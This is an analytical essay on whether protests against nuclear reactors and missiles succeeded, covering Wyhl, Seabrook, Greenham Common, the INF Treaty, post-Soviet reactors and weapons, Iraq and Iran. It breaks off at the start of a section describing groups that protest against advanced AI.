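Historians have closely studied several local fights over single reactors, which Giugni's national figures leave out, and the much larger campaign against nuclear missiles in the 1980s. They mostly agree about what the protesters did, but not about what would have happened without the protests.

### Wyhl

In the early 1970s the government of Baden-Württemberg, in south-west Germany, wanted to industrialise the upper Rhine valley and power it with nuclear reactors. It first chose a site at Breisach. Winegrowers there feared that steam from the cooling towers would block the sun and spoil their grapes. In the village of Burkheim, 889 of the 891 eligible voters signed a petition against the plant, according to Milder, in *Lokaler Protest im Oberrheintal*. The government postponed the project, then announced in July 1973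 that the reactor would go to Wyhl, a village of about 2,700 people a short way downriver.

Opponents of the Wyhl plant began with the official procedure. At a public hearing in July 1974, the presiding official skipped topics and left many people waiting to speak, so the opponents walked out and came back with a coffin labelled "Democracy". They also had reason to doubt the government's neutrality because the state premier, Hans Filbinger, sat on the supervisory board of the utility behind the project. In January 1975 the people of Wyhl voted on whether to sell the site, and 55% said yes. Engels (2003), in *Geschichte und Heimat*, points out that the government had threatened to expropriate the land if residents refused to sell. The neighbouring villages opposed the plant but had no vote.

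On February 18, 1975, about 300 local people, most of them middle-aged farmers and winegrowers, walked onto the site and stopped the machines. Police removed them two days later with water cannon. On February 23 some 25,000 people rallied nearby, and part of the crowd broke through the police line and retook the site. National television then showed film of the eviction in prime time. Filbinger blamed outside agitators, but viewers could see police dragging away farmers. The occupiers stayed until November, and the surrounding villages took turns keeping watch.

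Meanwhile, several municipalities and residents had sued, and in March 1975 an administrative court in Freiburg ordered a provisional halt to construction. Under an agreement signed in January 1976, the government and the utility dropped all legal action against the occupiers, kept construction on hold and commissioned more expert reports, while the citizens' groups gave up illegal protest. In 1977 the court ruled the building permit unlawful because of design flaws, not public opposition, according to the Global Nonviolent Action Database. A higher court reversed the ruling in 1982, freeing the government to build. But in 1984 Filbinger's successor said that the state no longer needed the plant, according to Archivnachrichten's *Ein Meilenstein der Umweltbewegung* (2024). The site is now a nature reserve.

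Engels thinks the delay was decisive because it lasted until West Germany's whole nuclear programme was in trouble. A rival explanation is that West Germany did not need the electricity. Filbinger had warned that lights would start going out by the end of the 1970s, but demand peaked at 58.8 gigawatts in 1985, when West German power stations could produce 98, according to Energy Transition's *German public became educated not fearful after Chernobyl* (2016).

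Weak demand can't be the whole explanation, though, because utilities in the same state completed two other large reactors, at Philippsburg in 1984 and Neckarwestheim in 1989. The state could do without another reactor because demand was weak, and the opposition helps explain why it gave up the one at Wyhl. Schaab similarly concludes in *Warum Wyhl?* that the plant no longer offered enough to justify another fight.

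The effects of the occupation and the lawsuit are harder to separate. The court might have stopped construction without the occupation, but the occupiers kept the builders out for the first few weeks and pressured the government to negotiate. They also had years of local organising behind them. Protesters who tried to repeat the occupation at Brokdorf and Grohnde, in northern Germany, fought pitched battles with better-prepared police, as Milder wrote for the Environment & Society Portal. Utilities finished both reactors.

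Campaigners sometimes claim much more. A statement published by ECOtrinova, an environmental group, credits them with preventing 14 reactors in the region. Schaab mentions an estimate that protest stopped a third of Germany's planned nuclear projects, but he doubts that anyone can tell. He gives the example of the nuclear fuel reprocessing plant at Wackersdorf, in Bavaria, which drew enormous protests, but which the company abandoned in 1989 after getting a better offer from France.

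### Seabrook

American activists heard about Wyhl and tried to repeat it at Seabrook, on the New Hampshire coast, where the Public Service Company of New Hampshire planned two reactors. According to Bupp's *Seabrook* (1985), a town meeting had approved the plan unanimously in 1972. Opposition grew afterwards, and the town voted against the plant four times, according to a Common Dreams article (2007) sympathetic to the protesters.

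On April 30, 1977, about 2,000 members and supporters of the Clamshell Alliance walked onto the Seabrook construction site. Police arrested more than 1,400 of them. Many refused to pay bail, so the state had to hold them in National Guard armouries, at great expense. After thirteen days it released 550 people without bail. Global Nonviolent Action Database's *Clamshell Alliance campaigns against Seabrook Nuclear Power Plant, New Hampshire, 1976-1989* records that people saw this as a huge victory for the protesters. But in June the federal Environmental Protection Agency approved the plant's cooling system, and construction resumed on August 1.

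A dispute over the plant's cooling water delayed the project more than the mass arrests did. The plant was to draw in more than a billion gallons of seawater a day and return it about forty degrees Fahrenheit warmer. The Seacoast Antipollution League, a local group, argued at hearings and in court that this would kill shellfish. Officials approved the cooling system, rejected it and approved it again, and Bupp writes that the dispute effectively paralysed the project from June 1975 to August 1978.

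The company's customers also objected to paying for a plant that didn't work yet. In May 1977, the month of the mass detention, state regulators let the company raise electricity prices by 20%, with half of the increase due to Seabrook. The state legislature voted to ban such charges until a plant was running, but the governor, Meldrim Thomson, vetoed the ban. His opponent, Hugh Gallen, made the charges a major issue in the 1978 election, won, and signed a new ban. The company soon decided that it couldn't afford its half of the project. In March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The accident scared off potential buyers for the company's share and forced the company to change the plant's design.

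| Date | Estimated cost | What had happened by then |
|---|---|---|
| 1972 | About $0.9 billion for two reactors | The company announced its plan |
| 1976 | $2 billion | The cooling dispute had begun |
| March 1979 | $2.6 billion | The state had banned charges for unfinished plants |
| March 1980 | $3.2 billion | Three Mile Island had led to design changes |
| 1989 | $6.3 billion for one reactor | Borrowing had become expensive and opponents had delayed the licence |

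Rising interest rates made every delay more expensive. American banks charged their best customers a little over 6% in early 1977 and more than 20% at times in 1980 and 1981. A company that borrows $1 billion and pays nothing back for five years owes $1.4 billion at 7% interest, but $2 billion at 15%. It therefore makes little sense to attribute Seabrook's higher cost to protesters or bankers alone, since a year's delay cost far more in 1981 than it would have in 1971. But Bupp puts much of the blame on the company's managers, who kept building after 1980, when owners of other half-built reactors were giving up.

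Seabrook's first reactor was ready in 1986. To get a licence, its owners needed an evacuation plan for everyone within ten miles, and some of those people lived in Massachusetts. Governor Michael Dukakis's staff concluded that a safe evacuation was impossible, and he refused to draft a plan. The federal regulator responded by letting utilities write their own, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Seabrook Clears Another Hurdle to Start-up* (1989). The company went bankrupt in January 1988. The reactor entered full operation in 1990 and still runs. The owners scrapped the second reactor when it was 25% complete, according to The Day's *25 years later, Seabrook remains pivotal in nuclear debate*.

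The Boston Globe's *Legacy of Seabrook nuclear protest debated* (2017) credits the protest with a significant role in the national backlash against nuclear power. Common Dreams said in 2007 that no American reactor ordered after the Seabrook prisoners' release had been completed. This is weaker evidence of the protest's effect than it seems, because reactor orders had already fallen from about 40 in 1973 to four in 1975, two years before the arrests. In Washington state, where the protests were much smaller, a group of public utilities abandoned four of its five reactors and in 1983 defaulted on $2.25 billion of bonds.

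Amory Lovins, a prominent critic of nuclear power, said in The Christian Science Monitor's *Public utilities desperate to recoup money invested in nuclear power* that the industry's basic problem was economics, not politics. He had no obvious reason to belittle the protesters. The Clamshell Alliance replies in *Nukes’ Achilles Heel* that people were behind these economic forces, and that activists helped end the charges to customers. That is a reasonable claim about New Hampshire. But voters could resent a 20% price rise without worrying about radiation, and litigants and officials did the most to delay the plant. The mass arrests probably mattered mainly as publicity.

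### The missile protests

In December 1979 NATO decided to station 572 American nuclear missiles in Western Europe from 1983, unless the Soviet Union agreed to limit its SS-20 missiles aimed at the region. In September 1981 a few dozen women walked from Cardiff to Greenham Common, an air base west of London that was due to receive 96 of the missiles, and set up camp outside. In December 1982 about 30,000 women joined hands around the nine-mile fence. Others cut through the fence or lay down in front of vehicles. Police arrested hundreds and bailiffs repeatedly cleared the camp, but the women kept coming back.

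In October 1983, well over a million people marched against nuclear weapons in Western Europe, including about 550,000 in The Hague. In the United States, the Nuclear Freeze campaign called for both superpowers to stop testing, making and deploying nuclear weapons. About a million people demonstrated in New York in June 1982, but the campaign worked mostly through institutions. That November, voters in eight of the nine states that held a referendum on a freeze supported it. The House of Representatives passed a non-binding resolution in favour the following May, but the Senate rejected it.

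In the short term, the protesters failed to keep the missiles out of any country except the Netherlands. Polls often found majorities against the missiles, but in 1983 British and West German voters re-elected governments that had promised to accept them. The West German parliament approved deployment that November by 286 votes to 226, and the Soviet Union walked out of the arms talks the next day. The Dutch governing coalition was divided, so it postponed its decision until 1985, and the country's 48 missiles had still not arrived when the superpowers banned them.

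That ban was the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which Ronald Reagan and the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, signed in December 1987. The two countries agreed to get rid of all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. By 1991 they had destroyed 2,692 missiles, and each had sent inspectors to check on the other.

### Who deserves credit for the INF Treaty?

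Lawrence Wittner, a leading historian of the movement against nuclear weapons, argues in *Confronting the Bomb* (2009) that public protest did more than anything else to restrain governments. Reagan had opposed every major nuclear arms agreement before he became president. In November 1981, a few weeks after huge marches in Europe, he offered to cancel the new American missiles planned for Europe if the Soviet Union scrapped its own. European protesters had already called for zero missiles on both sides. Wittner quotes Robert McFarlane, one of Reagan's national security advisers, who recalled that the White House saw the Freeze campaign as a threat to its weapons programme in Congress and to the president's re-election.

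This is good evidence that protest influenced what Reagan proposed, but weaker evidence that he meant the proposal seriously. Some officials liked it because they expected the Soviet Union to refuse it, which it did for more than five years.

Supporters of NATO's decision credit the alliance's firmness for the treaty. Margaret Thatcher and others argued that the Soviet Union had no reason to give up missiles while the West had nothing similar to trade. The final terms fit this account well, since the Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States only 846. Gorbachev later wrote that the treaty had removed a pistol held to his country's head, referring to American missiles that could reach Soviet territory within minutes. If the Greenham women had stopped the deployment in 1983, Reagan would have had much less to offer.

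But when the missiles arrived, the Soviet Union left the talks, and it accepted Reagan's basic terms only after Gorbachev took power in 1985. He wanted to cut military spending and thought the arms race made his country less safe. In February 1987 he removed the main obstacle to a treaty when he stopped insisting that it also limit Reagan's planned missile defences. A Soviet leader more like his predecessors might have refused for another decade, however many missiles NATO deployed.

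Reagan's own beliefs mattered too. Paul Lettow, who studied Reagan's private papers, found that Reagan had wanted to abolish nuclear weapons for decades. In *The Reagan Reversal* (1997), the political scientist Beth Fischer dates his softer approach to the Soviet Union to January 1984, more than a year before Gorbachev took office. She emphasises his growing fear of accidental war, strengthened by a television film about a nuclear attack on Kansas.

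Wittner can reply that protest also reached Gorbachev, who met Western doctors and scientists opposed to the arms race. In 1986 he let a private American group, the Natural Resources Defense Council, set up earthquake sensors near the main Soviet nuclear test site. This was a concession from a government that had long resisted inspections, and it helped show that the two sides could check on each other.

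Protest most likely pushed Reagan towards offering talks and helped determine what he offered, but the treaty probably would not have happened without Gorbachev. The marches had shrunk by 1987, so public pressure doesn't explain the treaty's timing well. This case is not enough to support Wittner's broader claim about all nuclear restraint since 1945. The treaty covered only about 4% of the world's nuclear warheads, and both superpowers had wanted to keep most of the rest.

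### After the victories

The campaigners at Wyhl ran an informal adult education programme on the risks of nuclear energy, with about 600 events over 13 years. Many people in the region supported the new Green Party. Schaab thinks the protest probably also contributed to the early boom in solar power there.

The missile movement faded more quickly. Membership of Britain's Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament fell from about 100,000 in 1984 to about 60,000 in 1991, although thousands of warheads remained. Some women stayed at Greenham until 2000 to protest against other nuclear weapons. When the United States left the INF Treaty in 2019, accusing Russia of cheating, no marches came close to the scale of those in 1983.

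The German anti-nuclear movement had its greatest success after the Fukushima disaster. In June 2011 parliament voted 513 to 79 to close every reactor by the end of 2022, and the last three shut in April 2023. Critics think the closures caused more deaths than they prevented.

*The German Nuclear Phase-Out* (2026), a report by the pro-nuclear campaign group WePlanet, estimates that Germany lost 800 terawatt-hours of nuclear electricity between 2011 and 2023, about two years of national demand. It says that fossil fuels, mostly coal, replaced almost all of this and had added 950 million tonnes of carbon dioxide by March 2026. In a 2019 paper, the economists Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha used hourly data from power plants to estimate that the extra air pollution killed about 1,100 people a year and that the phase-out's total cost to society was $12 billion a year. In the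 version published in 2022, they lowered the cost to between €3 billion and €8 billion but still found that it exceeded any plausible benefit.

Suppose a reactor accident would kill 50,000 people, more than most estimates for Chernobyl. Ten German reactors closed between 2011 and the end of 2017. Keeping them open would have been as deadly as the extra pollution from closing them only if the ten together had a 2.2% chance of such an accident every year, or one accident per 450 years of reactor operation. The world has had about one major release per 5,000 years of reactor operation, counting Chernobyl and the three reactors that melted down at Fukushima. Radiation from Fukushima has killed few people, if any.

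Defenders of the phase-out reply that Germany's wind and solar output grew by more than its nuclear output fell, and that the country burned less than half as much coal for electricity in 2024 as in 2011. Both claims are true, but Germany could have burned even less coal if it had kept its reactors running. The estimates from WePlanet and the economists all compare the actual outcome with one in which Germany built the same wind and solar farms and kept its reactors.

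A better reply is that Germany might have built fewer solar farms if its people had been content with nuclear power. The Greens and their coalition partners passed generous subsidies for renewable energy in 2000, shortly before they negotiated the first nuclear phase-out, and many of the same voters wanted both. The subsidies created a large market for solar panels and helped make them cheap around the world. This benefit is hard to quantify, but it would have to be subtracted from the cost.

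Defenders also point to dangers that don't appear in accident records, such as nuclear waste and war. In 2022 Russian troops seized a nuclear power station in Ukraine, which Schaab says nobody had foreseen. This is a real risk, but it is hard to see how it could justify closing reactors before coal plants that were killing people every year. The movement and the government could have chosen to close the coal plants first. The proportionality test for a protest against a technology has to count the harm done by whatever replaces it, and in Germany the replacement was probably more harmful than the reactors for at least a decade.

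### Sites, vetoes and majorities

Protesters had the best chance of succeeding where they could obstruct a single site and someone nearby had the legal power to stop the project. Political scientists call such a power a veto point.

| | Wyhl | Seabrook | Missiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed site | Yes | Yes | Bases in several countries, with launchers on trucks |
| Veto point | Courts could suspend the building permit | Permits, electricity prices and the evacuation plan | National parliaments, and each superpower in the treaty talks |
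| Majority | Against the plant in the region, but not in Wyhl itself | Against paying for the plant early | Often against the missiles in polls, but for governments that accepted them |
| What secured the result | Court-ordered delay, then the state's decision | A state law and the company's lack of money | A treaty |

A utility can move a planned reactor to another site, as the switch from Breisach to Wyhl showed, but it then has to repeat the hearings and permit applications. Missiles on trucks are much easier to move, so NATO could have sent them to another base even if the women had closed Greenham Common.

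Veto points can also disappear. Dukakis lost his when the federal regulator changed its rules, and Wyhl's opponents lost theirs when the Baden-Württemberg government eventually won in court. Delay still helped the opponents at Wyhl because the case for the reactor grew weaker every year. At Seabrook, delay made the plant ruinously expensive, but by 1986 the owners had spent most of the money and had a strong reason to finish the first reactor. The builders of the Lemóniz plant, which ETA opposed, had faced a similar incentive before the Spanish government cancelled it.

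Local majority support gave the Wyhl occupiers a better claim to speak for the people at risk than the women at Greenham had after the 1983 election. It also made the police less willing to use force, since some officers came from the area. But the village that owned the land had voted to sell it, so even at Wyhl, whether the occupiers spoke for local people depends on who counts as local. If a reactor endangers people beyond one village, the neighbours have a good case for a say. By the same reasoning, so do people who would breathe the smoke from a coal plant built in its place.

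Each campaign needed an institution to turn its pressure into a lasting decision. The Wyhl occupiers left in exchange for a written agreement, and opponents of higher prices in New Hampshire needed a new governor to sign their ban. In 1990, Britain's highest judges ruled in favor of the Greenham women, finding that the rules used to convict them were invalid because the government had ignored local people's ancient rights to use the common. By then the missiles were already leaving under the treaty, and no British court could have removed the Soviet ones.

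## What happened to dangerous technologies when governments fell?

The governments that faced the protests at Wyhl, Seabrook and Greenham Common all survived. In the Soviet Union, fear of nuclear reactors fed a wave of protest that ended with the break-up of the state. The republics that became independent in 1991 had to decide what to do with the reactors, and some republics also had nuclear weapons.

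### After Chernobyl

When the Chernobyl reactor exploded in April 1986, the Soviet national news took two days to report it, and the outside world learned of the fallout from workers at a Swedish power station. According to *Death of the Soviet Union* (Aris, Jegelevicius and Nuttall, 2021), Soviet leaders did not see environmentalism as political, so they let environmental protests grow until it was too late to stop them.

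In Lithuania, the group Žemyna formed in late 1987 to stop Moscow from expanding the Ignalina nuclear plant, which had the same type of reactor as Chernobyl. Thousands made a human ring around the plant in September 1988. Many of Žemyna's leaders helped found Sąjūdis, the movement that led Lithuania to independence. In Ukraine, activists fought the building of new reactors, including one at Khmelnytskyi. Armenians marched through Yerevan against the Metsamor nuclear plant and a chemical factory, and some of the same people soon led much larger demonstrations demanding that Nagorno-Karabakh, a mainly Armenian region of Azerbaijan, join Armenia.

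The protests that followed the Chernobyl disaster made it normal to criticise Moscow in public. They also led the Soviet government to scrap plans for dozens of reactors, more than any Western anti-nuclear movement achieved in so short a time. Mikhail Gorbachev later wrote that Chernobyl was "perhaps the real cause of the collapse of the Soviet Union", but he had some reason to blame the accident rather than his own decisions, and the Soviet economy was failing anyway.

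### Was it really about the reactors?

The political scientist Jane Dawson did fieldwork on these movements until 1995, interviewing activists and reading their private papers. In *Eco-Nationalism* (Dawson 1996), she argues that anti-nuclear protest was mainly a surrogate for nationalism. In her account, people resented rule from Moscow but could not safely say so, and they protested against Moscow's reactors instead. Her strongest evidence is that the movements shrank rapidly after 1991, although most of the reactors were still running.

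She also compared regions with different national identities, including Russia, Tatarstan and Crimea, and found that their protests differed accordingly. Baltic Worlds' *The country of mountains of black ash* (2008), a review of the book by the historian Per Högselius, reports her conclusion that the Lithuanian leaders had never been very interested in closing Ignalina. An environmental cause also appealed to Western governments. Sweden was glad to support a cleaner Baltic but wary of backing independence.

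Zigmas Vaišvila, who was Žemyna's deputy chairman, partly confirms this. He told Aris and colleagues that the green movement let people operate under "politically innocent slogans", but that the determination to fight for independence came later. This suggests that protest radicalised people, more than that they were nationalists in disguise.

Fear for the nation and fear of the reactor were also hard to separate. Žemyna warned that a meltdown could make all of Lithuania uninhabitable and so end it as a nation, and anyone who believed this could oppose the reactor for the nation's sake.

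The decline after 1991 is weaker evidence than it looks, because the consequences of closing a reactor had changed. In 2000 the Lithuanian sociologist Leonardas Rinkevičius described his country as a "double-risk" society, where people feared economic ruin as well as dangerous technology. Someone who sincerely feared Ignalina in 1988 might, by 1992, have been more afraid of a winter without heating. In Russia, where there was no foreign ruler to throw off, Dawson interprets the protests as a demand for local self-determination. That description is so broad that it would also fit the winegrowers at Wyhl.

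Dawson is probably right about many of the leaders, and her account explains why the movements grew so large so quickly, but it doesn't show that the marchers were unafraid of radiation. Either way, once the coalition had won independence, most of its members no longer needed the campaign against the reactors.

### The reactors after independence

| | Under Soviet rule | After independence |
|---|---|---|
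| Ignalina, Lithuania | Moscow stopped work on a third reactor in 1988 | The first reactor closed at the end of 2004 and the second at the end of 2009 |
| Ukraine | The republic's parliament banned new reactors in August 1990 | Parliament lifted the ban in October 1993 |
| Metsamor, Armenia | The government closed both reactors in early 1989 | One reactor restarted in November 1995 |

Lithuania learned the value of its nuclear reactors in 1990, when Moscow responded to its declaration of independence by cutting off its oil and most of its gas for more than two months. By 1993 the reactors, at Ignalina, were producing 88% of the country's electricity, and Lithuania could sell the surplus abroad.

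Western governments thought the reactors could not be made safe at a reasonable cost, and the European Union made closing them a condition of membership. Lithuania agreed, and joined in 2004. Many Lithuanians regretted the bargain as the final closure approached, even though opposition to the reactors had helped to start the country's independence movement. In an October 2008 referendum, about nine in ten voters wanted to keep Ignalina open for longer, but turnout was just under half, so the result was not valid and the plant closed as agreed.

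In 2012 more than 60% of Lithuanian voters opposed building a new nuclear plant. It seems they had wanted to keep their existing reactor but did not want to pay for another.

Ukraine's moratorium was supposed to last five years but lasted only three. The economy was collapsing, and the country could not pay for Russian oil and gas as prices rose towards world levels. Several reactors were nearly finished, so completing them looked like the cheapest way to get more power. A sixth reactor at Zaporizhzhia started up in 1995.

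Even Chernobyl kept running. After a fire disabled another of the plant's reactors in 1991, parliament voted to close all of them by the end of 1993, but it reversed that decision in the same month that it lifted the moratorium. In 1995 Ukraine promised the G7 countries and the EU that it would close the plant in return for financial help. The last reactor shut down in December 2000, more than nine years after independence.

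Armenia had the hardest time. Its anti-nuclear marches had grown into the campaign for Nagorno-Karabakh. In December 1988 an earthquake killed about 25,000 people and frightened the government into closing the Metsamor nuclear plant, though the plant was undamaged. Azerbaijan then cut off gas and rail traffic during the war over Karabakh, and Turkey closed its border too. For several winters many homes had electricity for only an hour or two a day, and people felled the trees in Yerevan's parks for firewood. The war had left the country unable to do without the plant, so the government restarted the newer reactor with Russian help.

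### South Africa's bombs

By 1989 South Africa's white minority government had secretly built six nuclear bombs and started a seventh. F. W. de Klerk became president that year and decided to get rid of them. Technicians had dismantled the weapons by the time the country joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in July 1991, and international inspectors later checked the records. De Klerk told parliament about the bombs in March 1993. Black South Africans voted in a national election for the first time in April 1994.

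The government had built the bombs partly because it feared Soviet-backed forces in southern Africa. De Klerk explained that the danger had passed, since Cuban troops were leaving Angola and the Cold War was ending. He also wanted to end the country's isolation. Many observers suspect that white officials also did not want a government led by the African National Congress (ANC) to inherit nuclear weapons. De Klerk legalised the ANC in February 1990 and formally ordered an end to the weapons programme the same month. The timing fits both explanations, and he may have had both reasons.

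In either case the old regime disarmed, and the change of regime mattered mainly because its leaders expected it. The ANC had opposed the bomb and kept the country in the treaty. But its governments also kept roughly 200 kilograms of highly enriched uranium from the old programme and refused American requests to give it up.

### The warheads Ukraine inherited

In July 1990, when it was still a Soviet republic, Ukraine promised not to have nuclear weapons. Chernobyl had turned many people against anything nuclear. The promise also served independence, because Soviet officers would be in charge of any Soviet missiles in Ukraine.

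The collapse of the Soviet Union left about 1,900 long-range nuclear warheads in Ukraine, the third-largest such arsenal in the world, along with thousands of smaller ones that went to Russia within months. Some Ukrainian politicians wanted to keep the long-range weapons as protection against Russia, but Moscow still controlled the launch codes. Ukrainian engineers might eventually have found a way around the codes, but the country would also have needed to maintain the warheads, and it was nearly bankrupt.

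In January 1994 Ukraine agreed with Russia and the United States to give up its nuclear weapons. In return it received American aid, relief from debts to Russia, and fuel for its nuclear power stations, which the independence movement had opposed. In Budapest that December, Russia, the United States and Britain also promised to respect its borders. The last warhead left in June 1996. Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and invaded the rest of the country in 2022.

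The change of regime led Ukraine to promise to give up its nuclear weapons, but it also gave the newly independent country its best reason to keep them, because it now had a powerful neighbour to fear. Ukraine probably disarmed because of outside pressure and poverty. Belarus and Kazakhstan also disarmed, and all three countries sent their warheads to Russia, whose new government kept most of the Soviet arsenal.

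### Iraq

Foreign governments may also try to remove a regime to get rid of its weapons. The United States and Britain invaded Iraq in March 2003, saying that Saddam Hussein had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding his nuclear programme.

The UN Security Council had not authorised the invasion. In November 2002 it had passed a resolution that gave Iraq a final chance to disarm and warned of "serious consequences", but several members voted for it on the understanding that it did not permit an automatic attack. The United States, Britain and Spain then proposed a second resolution and dropped it when they couldn't get enough support. The British government argued that Iraq's breaches had revived the Council's 1990 permission to use force. Kofi Annan, the UN secretary-general, later called the war illegal.

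Inspectors were back in Iraq by then, and less than two weeks before the invasion the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) told the Council that they had found no sign of a revived nuclear programme. Supporters of the war could fairly reply that Iraq had let the inspectors in only because an army was gathering on its border. They could add that the army couldn't wait there forever, but the inspectors had asked for only months more.

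After the invasion, the American-led Iraq Survey Group searched for more than a year and reported in 2004 that it had found no stockpiles of banned weapons. Iraq had ended its nuclear programme in 1991, after losing the Gulf War, and had destroyed most of its chemical weapons that year. The group also concluded that Hussein hoped to restart some programmes once sanctions ended, so the fear behind the war had some basis. But sanctions and inspections had already achieved the disarmament that the invasion was meant to bring about.

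The Iraq war was meant to remove weapons that did not exist. Amy Hagopian and colleagues surveyed 2,000 Iraqi households for a 2013 paper and estimated that about 405,000 more people had died by mid-2011 than would have died without the war. The estimate is very uncertain, with a range of 48,000 to 751,000, but even the lowest figure would be a terrible loss of life.

### Iran since June 2025

Iran did have a nuclear programme, and under a 2015 agreement it limited uranium enrichment to 3.67% and accepted strict inspections in return for sanctions relief. After Donald Trump withdrew the United States from the agreement, Iran built up a stockpile of uranium enriched to 60%, according to Middle East Eye's *US intel says war on Iran has not set back Iran's nuclear* (2026). A bomb normally needs about 90%, a short technical step from 60%.

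Israel attacked Iran in June 2025, and the United States joined by bombing the nuclear sites at Natanz, Fordow and Isfahan. Israel and the United States began a much larger war against Iran on February 28, 2026. The Security Council authorised neither attack.

The strikes destroyed or badly damaged all three enrichment plants that were known to be working. More than a year later, in October 2026, the IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, said his agency had seen no attempt to repair any of the bombed facilities (Business Standard, *Iran hasn't tried to repair nuclear sites hit in US strikes*, 2026).

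The time gained is less than the damage suggests. Before June 2025, American intelligence agencies thought Iran could build a bomb in three to six months. Afterwards they estimated nine months to a year, and two months of war in 2026 did not change the estimate, according to the Miami Herald's *US intelligence indicates limited new damage to Iran's nuclear program, sources say*. The Pentagon had earlier suggested a delay of up to two years. These estimates assume Iran has decided to build a bomb, and the intelligence agencies believe it stopped working on a warhead in 2003.

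The estimates may be too pessimistic about the strikes. Israel has killed many of Iran's leading nuclear scientists, and the former inspector David Albright thinks this makes it much less certain that an Iranian bomb would work. He said "you'd have to be delirious" to think Iran had come out of the war stronger (Iran International, *Top nuclear expert rejects claim Iran emerged stronger from war*, 2026).

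Inspectors have lost track of Iran's uranium enriched to 60%. They visited Iranian sites almost every day before the strikes, but in November 2026 they still could not locate 440.9 kilograms of it, as The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked* reported. That is enough for about ten bombs if Iran enriches it further. The IAEA thinks roughly half of it was in tunnels at Isfahan, but in recent months Iran has let inspectors visit only its Bushehr power station. In September the agency's board referred Iran to the Security Council for the first time in 20 years, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*.

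The war has also changed the debate inside Iran. On November 12 the Assembly of Experts, the clerics who choose the supreme leader, said that examining withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty and revising the country's defence doctrine was an "unavoidable" necessity (Tehran Times, *Assembly of Experts calls revision of Iran's defense doctrine an inevitable necessity*). *Совет экспертов Ирана заявил о рассмотрении выхода из Договора о нераспространении* (The Insider, in Russian) reports that the leadership has not decided to leave the treaty and that President Masoud Pezeshkian still supports a peaceful nuclear policy.

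Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981. In a 2011 study, the political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer concluded that the attack pushed Saddam Hussein into starting a secret nuclear weapons programme.

The attempt to change Iran's government has so far failed. In 2026, the first day of strikes killed Ali Khamenei, the supreme leader, who had issued a religious ruling against nuclear weapons. Trump urged Iranians to take over the government once the bombing stopped. No mass uprising followed, and within ten days the Assembly of Experts had chosen Khamenei's son Mojtaba to succeed him. Counts of the dead in Iran alone range from about 3,400 to more than 7,600. A June agreement to stop the fighting collapsed within weeks, according to Infokava's *Iran in Doha* (2026). On December 4, Iranian officials were still refusing to reopen the Strait of Hormuz except on their own terms, and the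 American navy was blockading Iran's ports (CBS News' *Iran doubles down on demands to end war*).

American officials said the 2015 agreement kept Iran about a year away from having enough material for one bomb. Although the two measures aren't identical, the strikes appear to have achieved a similar delay, without the inspections that came with the agreement. Defenders of the strikes can point out that the agreement's main limits would have expired, whereas a ruined enrichment plant can't be used until it is rebuilt.

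### What a new government inherits

A nuclear programme can outlast the government that started it, as Iran's did after the 1979 revolution. The Shah began building the Bushehr power station in the 1970s, and the clerics who overthrew him stopped the work and neglected the programme. Then Iraq invaded, attacked Iranian soldiers with chemical weapons and bombed the unfinished reactors. By the mid-1980s the Islamic Republic had revived the programme and was secretly looking for equipment to enrich uranium. Although its beliefs were very different from those of the Shah's government, it faced many of the same enemies and had inherited the half-built plant.

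The new governments in Lithuania, Ukraine and Armenia still needed electricity, and they now also had to worry about where it came from. A revolution replaces the people who make the decision, but the new leaders often have the same reasons to decide as their predecessors did, and poverty or war may give them more.

This tendency has exceptions. Argentina and Brazil both had secret enrichment programmes under military rule. Elected civilians took over in 1983 and 1985, opened the plants to each other's officials and set up a joint inspection agency in 1991. The change of regime probably helped, but relations had begun to improve under the generals, so the rivalry that sustained the programmes was already fading. Kazakhstan is another partial exception. A popular movement led by the poet Olzhas Suleimenov campaigned against the Soviet test site at Semipalatinsk, where the military had carried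 out 456 nuclear tests, and the republic's government closed it in August 1991. But the site was of little use to a country without its own bomb. Nuclear power was more useful because the country needed electricity, and voters approved a nuclear power station in 2024.

Even a new government that wants to abandon a technology may not control it at first. In 1992 an engineer named Leonid Smirnov stole about 1.5 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium from a Russian institute at Podolsk, a little at a time, because inflation had made his salary almost worthless. The police caught him by accident. When Hussein's government fell in April 2003, looters reached Iraq's main nuclear site at Tuwaitha before American troops had secured it, and villagers emptied barrels of uranium oxide to store water in them. The invaders had come to find dangerous materials, but they failed to guard these even though inspectors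 had already made their location public.

Expertise is harder to guard than uranium. A businessman who had supplied South Africa's uranium enrichment programme under apartheid later pleaded guilty to helping make equipment for Libya's programme. The jihadist group Islamic State, which grew out of the insurgency against the American occupation, made mustard gas in Iraq with help from people who had worked on Hussein's chemical weapons.

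Some of the worst dangers of the Soviet collapse did not materialise, partly because the United States spent billions of dollars securing weapons and paying former weapons scientists to do civilian work. In 1993 Kazakhstan told American officials about nearly 600 kilograms of highly enriched uranium in a poorly protected warehouse, and in autumn 1994 an American team packed it up and flew it to Tennessee. Kazakhstan could ask for that help because its ministries and police had survived independence. In Iraq, by contrast, the occupiers disbanded the army and dismissed many officials within weeks.

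## What have opponents of advanced AI done outside institutions, and could it stop a race?

Most opponents of advanced AI march, some break the law, and a few have gone on hunger strike, but they have not tried to replace a government. Several companies and at least two powerful countries are developing the same technology, so a protest that stops one company may leave the work to its rivals.

### The groups

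| Who | What they want | How they act |
|---|---|---|
| PauseAI | A halt to the most powerful systems | Lawful protest only |
| Stop AI | A permanent worldwide ban | Nonviolent lawbreaking |
| Pull the Plug | Binding citizens' assemblies on AI | Marches and disruption of industry events |
| Stop the AI Race | A promise from each lab to pause if all the others do | Marches |
| Opponents of data centres | A say over what companies build nearby | Hearings, lawsuits, votes and rallies |
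| Employees | Limits on how companies use AI or how fast they develop it | Letters, petitions and resignations |

PauseAI forbids its members to do anything illegal, according to Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* One of its leaders wanted it to be "the moderate base" for other organisations, ReadWrite's *'Pause AI' protestors are fighting to put AI development on hold* (2024) reported.

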